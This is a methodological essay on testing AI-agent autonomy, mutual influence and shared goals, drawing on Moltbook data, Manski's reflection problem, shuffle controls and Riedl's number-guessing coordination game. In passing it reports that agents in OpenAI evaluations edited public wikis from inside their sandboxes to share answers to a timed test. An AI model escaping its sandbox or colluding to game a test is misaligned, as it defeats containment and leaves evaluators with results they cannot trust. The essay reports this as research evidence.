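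Li did not know how any of the accounts were actually operated, and so could not measure an error rate. Li instead checked whether the rhythm of an account's posts was associated with its owner's profile and with what it posted. In the first version of the study, dated 7 February, 18.3% of the most regular accounts had owners without followers, compared with 28.5% of the most irregular, and irregular accounts also posted more promotional material. In the version of 12 February, which used more data and stricter rules, neither the owners' profiles nor the content was significantly associated with rhythm. Li concludes that rhythm, content and owner profile capture different aspects of human involvement, but it is also possible that rhythm does not capture human involvement.

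### The shutdown

This left one main piece of evidence for the method. A security breach took Moltbook offline, for 44 hours according to Li, and the site then cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li found that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular rhythms, compared with 36.9% of accounts overall. Li infers that people who had been prompting their agents came back at once, while scheduled agents stayed silent until their owners noticed the disconnection.

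The result is weaker than it looks because, if every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, an early return shows only that the owner was attentive. Such an owner may still let the agent determine what it writes. Li also reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and attributes the rise to scheduled agents resuming first because they needed no manual reconfiguration. This contradicts the first explanation, although the two findings cover different periods and might be compatible.

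The outage could have produced much of the 87.7%. Any account that posted before it and soon after it has one very long gap in its record. An agent with 30 gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours has a coefficient of variation of about 1.3, so Li's rule would classify it as human-influenced even though it kept to its schedule whenever the site was up. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but does not mention removing the outage. The 36.9% used for comparison is also out of date, since it matches the first version of the study and the final version gives 54.8%.

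Even the dates of the shutdown are uncertain. Li reports that Moltbook went down on 31 January at 17:35 and returned on 3 February at 13:25, about 68 hours later. But *Autoreflection* quotes Moltbook posts from 1 and 2 February, and *Form Without Function* reports a spike in activity on 2 February. If agents could post during the supposed shutdown, it was not the complete break in activity that the experiment requires.

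These problems also affect Li's best-known conclusion, that none of six viral phenomena on Moltbook began with a clearly autonomous agent. Three of them (talk of consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion) began with irregular accounts. A fourth, the manifestos against humanity, began with an ambiguous account. Li attributed the manifestos to people because their share of posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% after the restart, but the share would also have fallen if they were a passing fashion.

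An irregular posting rhythm proves little, as the consciousness case shows. The first post Li found on the subject discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and Li thought it sophisticated enough to suggest careful human writing. Language models write such posts easily. An agent called Dominus, which had a post titled "Error Correction is Everywhere", probably wrote it. *Autoreflection* found that on the same night Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. A program was clearly posting, although a person may have told it what to write about.

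### Four accounts that commented together

Li's evidence of human control is much stronger for four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone. Together they wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of all those collected up to 5 February. Nearly all of these comments with a usable timestamp came on that day. The accounts targeted new posts with few upvotes, and on the 877 posts where at least two of them commented, the median interval between their comments was 12 seconds. All four accounts then went quiet at about the same time.

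Li concludes that one person ran all four accounts with a script that went through posts in order. The 12 seconds alone would not prove this, because separate programs watching the same list of new posts would also comment at nearly the same time. All four also started and stopped together, which makes a common operator more likely. But their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which Li acknowledges could mean several operators, or one who used many different prompts.

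If Li is right about the script, the four accounts were coordinated by design, since the script set where and when each of them commented. To check whether the accounts influence each other, a tester with access to the site could block one and watch the rest. If the others keep commenting on the same posts at the same times, they are probably following a script.

### How far a person's influence travels

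People can also influence agents they do not own. Fortune (2026) quotes a comment that a post about robot consciousness enters the context of every bot that reads it and sets off similar posts. One owner's prompt might therefore cause hundreds of posts that no person requested.

Li tried to measure how quickly a person's influence fades as agents reply to one another. In the first version of the study, the half-life was 0.65 levels of reply, which would mean that most of the influence is gone after two replies. In the final version, it is 0.58 levels for threads started by human-influenced accounts and 0.72 for threads started by autonomous accounts.

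These figures come from the length of the texts. In the human-influenced threads, the average fell from 119 words in the opening post to 65 in direct replies and 16 at the next level. In the autonomous threads, it went from 67 to 68 to 38. Replies can be shorter than opening posts regardless of who prompted the opening post, and a ten-word reply can be entirely about what the owner wanted discussed. The averages also don't fit the half-lives well. With a half-life of 0.58 levels, only 30% of the length should remain after one level if it decays towards zero, but 65 words is 55% of 119. In the autonomous threads, the length did not fall at all from opening posts to direct replies.

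A better measure would track a recognisable idea as it passes between agents. Eudaemon_0 picked up its concept of sincerity from AI-Noon, an agent that assisted a Muslim household and had Sufi teachings and prayer reminders in its instructions. According to *Autoreflection*, AI-Noon also explained *isnad*, the chain of narrators by which scholars authenticate a saying of the Prophet. Eudaemon_0 adopted that idea too, and a week later a third agent credited Eudaemon_0 with the idea in a post about whether it could trust its own memory files. The subject probably came from AI-Noon's owner, but other agents spread it, and it lasted much longer than two replies. One case doesn't show how common this is. An experimenter could find out by planting an unusual idea in a random half of a set of opening posts and counting how often it turns up later, both below those posts and elsewhere on the site.

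### Degrees of autonomy

A person may choose some aspects of an agent's behaviour (its goal, method, timing and partners) while the agent chooses others. S1nth, an agent quoted in *Autoreflection*, wrote that its owner had told it to go and post while he scrolled on his phone. If this is true, he chose the timing and left the content to the agent. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), the researchers set both the schedule and the routine. They ran their Moltbook agents every 20 minutes through seven steps, which included replying to any comments on the agents' posts. An observer who counted replies would have found the agents sociable and regular, even though people had set the schedule and told them to reply.

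A regular posting rhythm does not show that the content is the agent's own, because a timer can just as easily publish a text that a person wrote last week. Very fast posting doesn't show this either. The agent Eudaemon_0 wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days, almost half of them within five seconds of the one before, so software was certainly sending them. But it posted mostly about trust and security between agents, and its owner, who had given it the job of building a security tool of that kind, may have had good reason to want the subject discussed.

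The three claims need different choices to be the agents' own:

- For a *shared objective*, a person may set the goal, pick the team and say when to start. The agents must choose the method, including who does what and how to adjust when a partner fails.
- For a *society*, owners may set each agent's goals and its visiting hours. The agents must decide for themselves whether to follow a custom and how to treat those who break it. They therefore need some say over their partners, since refusing to deal with someone is one of the few penalties open to them.
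- For an *economy*, an owner may set the goal and the budget, but the agent must be free to reject the terms or the trading partner.

None of the claims requires agents to choose when they become active, so even a perfect measure of timing would leave most of the question unanswered.

### When the prompt already asks for cooperation

Moltbook's instruction files for agents included the lines "communities need participation to thrive" and "be the friend who shows up". OpenClaw's standard personality file has opened with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Agents given these instructions may just be following them when they welcome newcomers or question their own identity. Li attributed the habit of writing about "my human", one of the six viral phenomena, to the platform's suggestion that agents share something they had helped their human with.

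Finding an instruction in the prompt does not prove that it caused the behaviour. *Form Without Function* compared archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and identified six changes over 40 days. Agents ignored the advice to upvote good posts until the site made upvoting a step in the checklist they ran on each visit. A tester should therefore remove the instruction for a random half of the agents. If those agents stop cooperating and the rest continue, the cooperation depended on the instruction.

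If the agents carry on without people directing them, their behaviour may still come from training. *Autoreflection* argues that training cannot explain what agents wrote about Moltbook in its first days, because their models were finished before the site opened. That is convincing for facts about Moltbook, which must have reached the agents through their prompts or other agents' posts. But it doesn't cover general habits, such as being agreeable or helping whoever asks, which a model can bring to any site. A tester can't remove the training from a finished model, but can check how selectively an agent helps. Some requests can come from the agent's supposed partners and others, equally easy to meet, from strangers with no connection to the group. If the agent helps both equally, its help is not evidence of a shared objective or of membership in a society.

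Cooperative prompts weaken some of the three claims more than others. Agents whose operator told them to work together can still share an objective. But if the prompt also tells them to help any partner who gets stuck, such help is no longer a sign of a shared objective, and the tester has to look at how they respond to difficulties the prompt does not mention. A society is harder to show, because a rule that the operator wrote into every agent's prompt is the operator's rule. It could become the agents' own if they kept following it after the operator deleted it and they had only one another's conduct to go by.

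## Ruling out a common cause

Once a tester knows that people did not direct the agents, the tester needs to show that the agents influence each other, which all three claims require. A common cause can make agents behave alike without such influence, and AI agents have far more in common than people do. Two agents running on one model use the same billions of internal numbers. If their prompts also match, they differ only in what they have read and in the randomness in how the model picks words. Two such agents will often choose the same subject for a first post.

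On Moltbook, the shared instruction page adds to this. *Form Without Function* describes three abrupt shifts in the site's activity. Comments peaked at 2.2 million in a single day in early February. A week later, agents were creating up to 148,897 posts a day while comments fell below 10,000. After 1 March, daily posts halved. The Passau researchers trace all three shifts to changes in the instructions. Someone who saw only the daily totals might have concluded that a community had lost interest in discussion and turned to publishing.

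### How alike different models are

A group of models from different companies is less varied than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. It counted only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will agree on right answers anyway. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random guessing among the wrong options would give 33%. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

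Random guessing is a weak null model, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so unrelated models can make the same mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that accounts for tempting answers. For each pair of models, it estimates from all the other models how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) instead allows for each model's preference for certain answer positions. It found that GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models share some confident errors, but it had only 46 questions to compare, and one comparison, based on 12 shared errors, was not statistically significant.

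Shared errors matter when people treat agreement among agents as confirmation. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Open-ended writing is harder to compare. Researchers usually convert each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that points in a similar direction to the lists for texts with similar meanings. The *cosine similarity* of two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if the texts are unrelated. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to open-ended prompts. The 50 most similar responses to a prompt typically came from about eight different models. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it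 to a river.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the earlier paper used responses to unrelated prompts as its baseline. Any two answers to the same prompt will resemble each other more than answers to unrelated prompts do. Among pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% exceeded the similarity of 0.8 that the earlier paper had counted as convergence. The reply leaves open whether the hivemind is real. A test of interacting agents therefore needs a baseline of agents that had the same prompt but did not interact.

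### What observation alone cannot settle

More data do not always solve the problem, as the economist Charles Manski showed in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). He called the difficulty the *reflection problem*. Someone who knows nothing about mirrors and sees a person and their reflection move together cannot tell which one causes the other to move. It is similarly hard to tell whether a group's average behaviour affects its members, because the average is made up of the members' own behaviour.

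A simplified version of his argument needs only a little algebra. Let y be how much an agent writes about consciousness and x how strongly its own prompt favours the subject. Let ȳ and x̄ be the averages of these in its community. Suppose that

y = bȳ + cx̄ + dx.

Here b is the influence of what the other agents write, and d is the effect of the agent's own prompt. The term with c covers anything else that comes with being in a community of such agents, for example a community description that encourages the subject. Averaging both sides over the community gives ȳ = (c + d)x̄ / (1 − b). If we put this back into the first equation, we get

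y = [(c + bd) / (1 − b)]x̄ + dx.

We can therefore estimate d and the coefficient on x̄ from the data, but these two values are not enough to recover both b and c. For example, when d = 1, the coefficient is 1 if b = 0.5 and c = 0, which means the agents influence one another strongly, but it is also 1 if b = 0 and c = 1, which means they don't influence one another at all.

A record of who talked to whom generally does not help rule out a common cause, as Shalizi and Thomas showed in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (2010). They use the question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? If Ian jumps after Joey, Joey may have inspired him. *Homophily*, the tendency of similar people to form ties with each other, could also explain it. Ian and Joey may have become friends because both like jumping off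 bridges, or because both love roller-coasters, which reflects a taste for thrills that nobody recorded. Or the bridge may be collapsing under both of them.

In the proof, what Joey did yesterday is evidence about his character. Because he and Ian are friends, it is also evidence about Ian's character, and so about what Ian will do today. Joey's past behaviour therefore predicts Ian's future behaviour even if neither influences the other. Knowing who acted first does not remove this correlation, and neither does assuming that all the relationships are linear. On Moltbook, an agent whose prompt makes it anxious about memory may reply to posts about memory and then write its own, which would look as though it had picked up the subject from the others.

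The chain breaks if we can observe either the traits that drive the behaviour or those that drive the choice of friends. Sociologists can rarely observe these traits, but a company that runs its own agents often can. The company can also assign partners at random, so that similarity between agents doesn't affect which ones interact.

### Five controls

The most informative control is to run the same agents again with the same tasks, instruction page and news, but without letting them see one another's messages. If they are still as similar as before, the messages did not cause the similarity. This controls for the model, the prompts and the news, since all three stay the same.

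The tester has to check that the channel is really closed. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) describes agents in OpenAI's evaluations that discovered they could edit some small public wikis from inside their sandboxes, the restricted environments meant to contain them. The agents used the wikis to pass one another questions and answers from a timed test. Closing the channel also doesn't show what in the messages made the difference, since an agent with nothing to read may behave differently just because its context is emptier. The tester can therefore do a second control run in which the agents read messages recorded from a separate group. If they behave just as they do with their live partners, they are responding to text in general and not to those partners in particular.

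If a new run is impossible, the tester can compare pairs that interacted with *pairs that never met*, matched on model, community and day. Suppose that 1,000 interacting pairs make the same choice 80% of the time and 1,000 pairs of matched strangers do so 78% of the time. (These numbers are made up.) Next to the 50% that coin flips would give, 80% looks like overwhelming evidence of coordination. But the strangers show that nearly all of it occurs without contact. The standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of its random error, is

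√(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 1,000) ≈ 0.018.

The gap of 2 percentage points is about 1.1 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.6 to +5.6 points, so the data don't rule out a modest influence. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points, the tester would need about 6,500 pairs of each kind. This assumes that the pairs are independent. If 1,000 pairs come from only 100 agents, one odd agent affects many pairs, and the real uncertainty is larger.

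Matching also cannot remove similarities that the tester has no record of. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, followed 42 Moltbook communities for 18 weeks. In 31 of them, posts became more alike relative to the platform as a whole, and the communities' vocabularies grew apart. The agents active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks did not grow more alike, which suggests that the change did not come from agents adopting local customs. Newcomers' first posts already had an average similarity of 0.47 to their community's centre, compared with 0.34 to the centre of another community chosen at random. Li and colleagues conclude that communities attract agents that already fit in, and that these agents also stay longer.

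The study's evidence counts against slow adaptation, but it doesn't rule out fast adaptation. An agent can read a community's page before writing its first post there and imitate what it sees, so that it seems to have fitted in from the start. The study also found that first posts match the community better than the agents' profile descriptions do, but we would expect this whether the agents imitated the community or already fitted in. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by assigning newcomers to communities at random.

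Mixing models from different companies helps rule out one model's quirks as the cause. If the agents still behave alike, the cause may be influence, but it may also be the overlap between models that Kim and colleagues measured. If they behave less alike, it may be because they no longer share a model, or because different models interpret each other's messages less accurately. Ideally, both the mixed and the single-model groups include partners and strangers. Influence should then make partners more alike than strangers in both groups.

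With existing data, a tester can also *shuffle partners*, keeping every text but randomly reassigning which text each reply answers. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) did this in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, using Moltbook comments that a program had labelled negative, neutral or positive. In the real data, 29.7% of replies to negative texts were negative. After the shuffle, the figure was 19.7%, about the same as the share of negative comments overall. So negative texts attract more negative replies than chance would produce.

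The paper's main conclusion, that replies tend to neutralise negative content, holds up less well under the same control. Of the replies to negative texts, 53.4% were neutral, compared with 53.8% after the shuffle. Neutral replies followed negative posts so often because more than half of all comments were neutral. Even the excess of negative replies need not be emotional contagion, since a post about a data breach and a comment on it will both contain negative words.

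Other shuffles keep more of the original structure. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) rewired the network at random but kept each agent's number of links. The real network had more tightly knit groups than the rewired ones, so differences in how active the agents are cannot explain the groups, but common interests could. Christoph Riedl has used related shuffles to look for shared goals.

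*Shuffling times* keeps the partners but changes when each of them acted. If two agents are similar only because they have the same lasting habits, they will still be similar after the shuffle. If the similarity disappears, it depended on timing, and the cause could be a partner's message or the day's news. Shuffling only within the same hour keeps the news roughly constant, though it can't rule out the effect of a news item that reached both agents within minutes.

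A shuffle is only useful if it can change the result. Ben chaabane and colleagues also shuffled the days of the comments, and their percentages for replies came out exactly the same, because those percentages depend on which text each comment answered and not on its date. In a separate test, the average sentiment of a day's posts correlated about equally with that of comments on the same day (0.55) and the next day (0.54). The researchers take this as a sign that sentiment does not spread from day to day. But the correlations would also be similar if the sentiment of posts and comments drifted together over several months, so the comparison is weak evidence about influence.

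### Testing for socialisation on Moltbook

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, by Ming Li, Xirui Li and Tianyi Zhou, applies several of these ideas to Moltbook's first twelve days. It defines AI socialisation as a change in an agent's observable behaviour caused by sustained interaction with other agents, beyond any change from the agent's own drift or outside events. The definition therefore excludes changes due to a common cause.

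They first averaged the embeddings of each day's posts across the whole site. This average soon became almost identical from one day to the next, while individual posts remained different from one another. The stability is weak evidence of anything social, because averages of thousands of posts from the same models would be stable even if no agent read another's posts. After the first three days, posts also stopped moving closer to their ten nearest neighbours.

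For each agent with at least ten posts, they then compared the first half of its posts with the second. If c₁ and c₂ are the average embeddings of the two halves, the agent's drift is

D = 1 − cos(c₁, c₂).

The agents drifted modestly, and those that posted more drifted less. Part of that difference is probably statistical, since an average of many posts fluctuates less. The agents did not drift in a common direction, and they were about as likely to move away from the site-wide average as towards it.

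The feedback test asks whether agents write more of what earns votes. It divides an agent's posts into successive windows of ten and picks out the three highest-scoring and three lowest-scoring posts in each. Let "dist" be 1 minus the cosine similarity of two average embeddings. The measure is

NP = [dist(next, low) − dist(current, low)] − [dist(next, high) − dist(current, high)],

where "current" and "next" are the averages of two successive windows. NP is positive if the next ten posts move away from the unpopular ones and towards the popular ones. As a null model, the researchers shuffled the scores within each window, which breaks the link between a post and its votes but leaves the agent's drift intact. The real values centred on zero and almost completely overlapped the shuffled ones.

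The last of these tests concerns comments. When an agent comments on a post, does its own writing become more like that post? The researchers took the agent's 20 posts before the comment and its 20 posts after it, and calculated

Δ = (average similarity to the post afterwards) − (average similarity before).

Subtracting the earlier similarity allows for agents that comment on subjects they already write about. For comparison, they calculated the same figure for random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. Again, the values centred on zero and looked much like the baseline. (A further probe, of the agents' shared memory, also found little.)

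These results are good evidence against large, lasting changes in what agents write about, but weaker evidence against influence in general. Averaging over a window of 20 posts dilutes a brief response. If only the next post reacted, and its similarity to the target rose by 0.3, the average would rise by only 0.015. The paper plots the distributions without giving their averages, so a shift of that size would be easy to miss. Filling both windows also takes 40 posts, while the average author in the data wrote about 7.5. The test therefore draws mainly on unusually busy accounts, some of which were probably scripts.

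More importantly, embeddings of posts do not record actions. An agent might read about a better backup program, install it and never mention it. It might start ignoring another agent or send it money. In each case the agents would have influenced one another, but the embeddings of their posts might not change.

### When the record includes what agents saw

The wiki that De Marzo and colleagues studied shows influence more clearly, because its edit history records both what each agent wrote and what was visible at the time. The main analysis covers 1,201 usernames, most of them active for only a few hours in June 2026. The agents had to invent their own names, and built them from pieces such as "Scout" or "Helper". If a piece appeared in a fifth of the last 30 names, about a fifth of newcomers used it.

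To separate copying from the model's own habits, the researchers looked at pairs of competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of the test. They describe the chance that an agent writes form A as

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ,

where ρ is the share of form A among the instances already on the page. The number μ_A is the chance that an agent writes A even when the page shows only B, and μ_B is the reverse. If the two add up to 1, the page makes no difference and habit explains everything. If both are 0, the agent simply copies. Their sum averaged 0.09 for terms coined on the wiki, 0.23 for near-synonyms and 0.28 for habits such as capitalisation.

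The coined terms are the most convincing evidence, since a model is unlikely to come up with them without having seen them. However, nobody randomised what the agents saw, and the server did not log what they read. Agents on the same page also often had the same task, and its wording may have favoured certain synonyms. Even so, a common cause would have to be quite specific to produce different conventions on different pages.

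These findings are consistent with the near-zero results from Moltbook. The wiki study measured how an agent's wording depended on the page in front of it, while the Moltbook tests checked for a change in meaning that lasted over many posts. Text in a language model's context strongly affects what it writes, but that influence can disappear once the text is no longer in the context.

### Human-like statistics

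Many mechanisms can produce the regularities that De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found on Moltbook, which are sometimes taken as a sign of social life. These include the very unequal activity and a steady fading of attention, with a ten-hour-old post receiving new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) suggests three explanations for the inequality: models trained on human text may reproduce human deference to popular accounts, the site displays vote counts and trending posts, and agreeable models may rarely challenge the top accounts. Attention would also fade if a feed pushed old posts out of view.

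On the wiki, a list of recent edits could be enough to draw many agents to the same pages. De Marzo and colleagues simulated agents with no preference for popular pages. Each agent either created a new page, with a probability of 26%, or picked one at random from the last 100 lines of the list. In this model, 2.8% of pages attracted at least 20 agents, compared with 3.1% in the real data. Each edit put a page back at the top of the list, where the next agent was more likely to find it.

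Some of the similarity to human platforms also depends on which data are included or which period is studied. On Moltbook, the researchers excluded posts flooded by spam bots, and those posts held about half of the stored comments. The clean power law they saw for comments per post in the launch phase did not last over the full eight months.

### Copies that agree without communicating

The hardest case is when copies reach the same decision without any contact. For example, 50 copies of one model might each sell the same product for a different owner. If they all learn that costs have risen by 5%, each might raise its price by 8%. Customers would face the same prices as if the sellers had conspired, but the sellers are not coordinating autonomously. The price rise has a common cause, and blocking communication between the sellers wouldn't prevent it because they weren't communicating.

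The case is less clear if each copy raises its price because it expects the others to do so. The economist Thomas Schelling described something similar among people in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). People were asked where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. Many considered what the stranger would choose and picked Grand Central Station at noon.

A tester can find out whether the copies do this by telling a random half of them that the other sellers are people. If that half sets different prices from the rest, the copies' expectations about the other sellers matter. Even then, the copies do not influence each other. If the tester cuts one copy's price, the others will not react, because they cannot see it. All three claims require mutual influence, so none of them holds for these copies, however well their choices fit together.

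Courts have long faced the same problem in competition law, which forbids firms to agree on prices but does not forbid all similar behavior. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court rejected a complaint that regional telephone companies had conspired to stay out of one another's territories, because it relied on parallel conduct that each company had its own reasons to choose. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Wood Pulp* (1993) that parallel conduct proves collusion only if there is no other plausible explanation.

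American courts therefore look for *plus factors*, such as contacts between the firms or a move that would have hurt each firm if the others had not joined in. Such a risky move by an ordinary firm suggests that it had some assurance from its rivals. The move is weaker evidence when the agents are copies of one model, because a copy can expect the others to reason as it does and so may need no assurance.

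Parallel conduct in the legal sense also includes cases where one party influences another. A petrol station that matches the price across the road is responding to its rival, but it has not agreed to anything. Likewise, a tester who has shown that trading agents influence one another's prices still has to show that they made an agreement.

The *Eturas* case, which the Court of Justice decided in 2016, is the closest parallel to agents that share an instruction page. Lithuanian travel agencies used one online booking system, whose administrator sent them a message announcing a cap on discounts. The court held that sending the message did not by itself prove that the agencies knew about it, but that those that did know could be presumed to have taken part unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting publicly or by consistently giving larger discounts.

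## Testing for a shared goal

Agents that influence one another may still be working towards different things. Suppose that two agents maintain the same website and the number of faults falls every day. At least three situations would produce this record:

- *The same goal, pursued separately.* Each agent has to remove faults and takes the next one from a list. If one stopped, the other would go on exactly as before.
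- *Goals that happen to fit.* One agent has to delete unused code, and the other has to make the pages load faster. Each makes the other's job easier without trying to.
- *A shared goal.* Both agents work towards a site without faults and arrange their work around each other. If one gets stuck, the other helps or takes over.

A tester can look for statistical signs that the agents complement one another, or can disturb the group and watch how its members react.

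### A game that identical agents lose

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used the statistical approach. In his game, ten agents each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, see one another's guesses or find out how many of them there are. After each round, they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

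Agents that all behave alike usually lose. Suppose ten agents must guess whole numbers that add up to 134, and each searches by halving the remaining range. They all guess 25, which is too high (250), then 12, which is too low (120). Guesses of 18 and 15 are too high, 13 gives 130, and 14 gives 140. No whole number lies between 13 and 14, so the group is stuck. To reach 134, the agents would have to guess differently, for example with six guessing 13 and four guessing 14.

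Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The *plain* prompt explains the game and recommends halving the range. The *persona* prompt adds an invented character, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt, here called *think about others*, keeps the personas and tells each agent to consider, as a secondary approach, what the others might guess.

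### Measuring what agents carry jointly

Riedl's tests use *mutual information*, I(X; Y), which is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is measured in bits, and learning the result of a fair coin toss gives one bit. *Synergy* is information about a future outcome that is available only from several agents' behaviour taken together. For example, if two people each toss a fair coin, neither result alone reveals whether the two match, but both together do.

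He first subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess and sorted the results into high and low. For the *pairwise test*, he then measured how well two agents' current guesses predict the next guesses of both. This information has four parts:

I(both now; both next) = unique to agent 1 + unique to agent 2 + redundancy + synergy.

Redundancy is the information that either agent's guess would reveal on its own. The group's score is the median synergy over all its pairs. But the theory supplies only three equations for the four parts, so the analyst has to choose a definition of redundancy. Riedl and Rosas (2026) acknowledge in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that researchers have proposed several definitions and that none is best for every purpose.

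The *group-signal test* follows one quantity that describes the whole group. Let V be the group's error in this round, V′ its error in the next, and X₁ to Xₙ the agents' current guesses. The score is

S = I(V; V′) − [I(X₁; V′) + … + I(Xₙ; V′)].

It is positive if the group's present state predicts its next state better than the agents' separate contributions added together.

Two agents are enough to show how it works. Let each hold a random bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let V be whether the bits differ. Suppose V persists, so that a pair whose bits differ now will also differ in the next round, although which agent holds the 1 changes at random. Across many such pairs, half of them differing, V predicts V′ perfectly, which is worth 1 bit. Either agent's bit alone is worth nothing as a predictor:

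S = 1 − (0 + 0) = +1 bit.

Now let both agents copy a single bit that persists, and let V be that bit. V again predicts V′ perfectly, but so does each agent's own bit:

S = 1 − (1 + 1) = −1 bit.

The formula subtracts the same information once for every agent that carries it, so ten copying agents would score 1 − 10 = −9. Agents that act identically therefore get low scores even when that is the right way to reach a shared goal, as when ten people push a stalled van. A negative score is no evidence against a shared goal, and Riedl and Rosas add that it can also hide real synergy.

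A positive score does not establish a shared goal either. The first pair would still score +1 if a program had set both bits. Agents that only respond to public feedback can also score slightly above zero. For example, three agents might each choose high or low separately, with a 60% chance of going against the last majority. The majority then carries 0.064 bits about the next majority, and each agent's own choice carries 0.017 bits about it, so S is about +0.01. These agents respond to the group's result, but none takes on a role that complements the others' roles.

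Riedl's *triplet test* starts from I₃, the information that three agents' guesses together carry about the group's next error. A high I₃ means that these agents' behavior is closely tied to the group's outcome. Riedl then subtracts the information carried by the most informative pair of the three. If the remainder, G₃, is above zero, no pair carries all the information that the three carry together.

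Riedl shuffled the data in two ways to create null models. Shuffling within a round randomly reassigns that round's guesses among the agents, which keeps their sum but removes lasting roles, such as an agent always guessing low. Shuffling over time changes the order of the rounds. According to the main text, this keeps each agent's own pattern but breaks its alignment with the others. According to the appendix, however, the shuffle used for the corrected scores moves blocks of two rounds for all the agents together, so guesses from the same round stay together. Beating that baseline shows that the order of the rounds matters, but public feedback alone could produce that result. Riedl therefore added a stricter baseline of simulated agents that simply halve the range.

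### What the groups did

The table gives the main results for GPT-4.1. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect.

| Test | Plain | Persona | Think about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise synergy: groups with p below 0.05 | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Group signal: p-value for all groups | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| I₃: p-value for all groups | 0.974 | 0.846 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
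| G₃ | slightly positive (p = 0.026) | about zero | about zero |

Riedl concludes that only the groups told to think about others became integrated, goal-directed units. The evidence for this is mainly I₃, but a separate analysis also found that agents in these groups differed most consistently from one another in how high they guessed. The same groups show the weakest evidence for synergy. Riedl attributes this to their agents aligning with the group's overall result, which made their behaviour stable but partly redundant. That is plausible, since redundancy lowers scores on the tests, but it also means that high synergy is not a good sign of a shared goal.

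The group-signal result is weaker than it looks from its p-values. Only about 3.5% of individual groups were significant at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance. The tiny p-values come from pooling many groups, most of which presumably had a slight effect in the same direction.

The pairwise result also depends on the analysis. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three classes instead of two and removed each agent's linear trend, the plain and persona groups passed while the think-about-others groups clearly failed (p = 0.991). Against the simulated halving agents, only the think-about-others groups passed (p = 0.025). Riedl prefers the halving baseline because it removes the behaviour that agents would show if each followed the feedback independently. This is a good reason, but a p-value of 0.025 is weak evidence when so many tests were run.

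GPT-4.1's success rate at the game did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, though groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). Riedl estimated that the think-about-others prompt raised the success rate by about 3 percentage points by increasing synergy, but the confidence interval reaches zero.

He repeated the experiment with four other models. The table shows how many of their groups found the target.

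| Model | Plain | Persona | Think about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Each figure comes from about 100 groups, so gaps of less than about 13 points could be chance. Personas probably helped Gemini and Qwen3, but there is no sign that thinking about others helped any model beyond that. Differences between agents were not enough for success either. In the smallest model, 86% of the plain groups had agents with measurably different habits, yet nearly all of those groups still swung between too high and too low. The I₃ result held for both Llama models and Gemini but not for Qwen3, whose pooled p-value was 1.

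Some agents running on Qwen3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, got stuck when 8 had been too low and 9 too high. They kept rereading the instructions without concluding that the other agents must have changed their guesses. Riedl had to add a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

Human groups often find a similar remedy without help. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares AI groups with earlier data from people playing the same game. In large human groups, 19% of players kept one number throughout a game when the feedback gave the size of the error, so the other players had fewer changing numbers to adjust to. No AI player did this under any of the prompts. The AI groups also overreacted to errors. Going by the paper's average slopes, human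 groups whose sum was 30 too low would raise it by about 23, and AI groups by about 42. Human groups generally got faster from one game to the next, while most AI groups did not.

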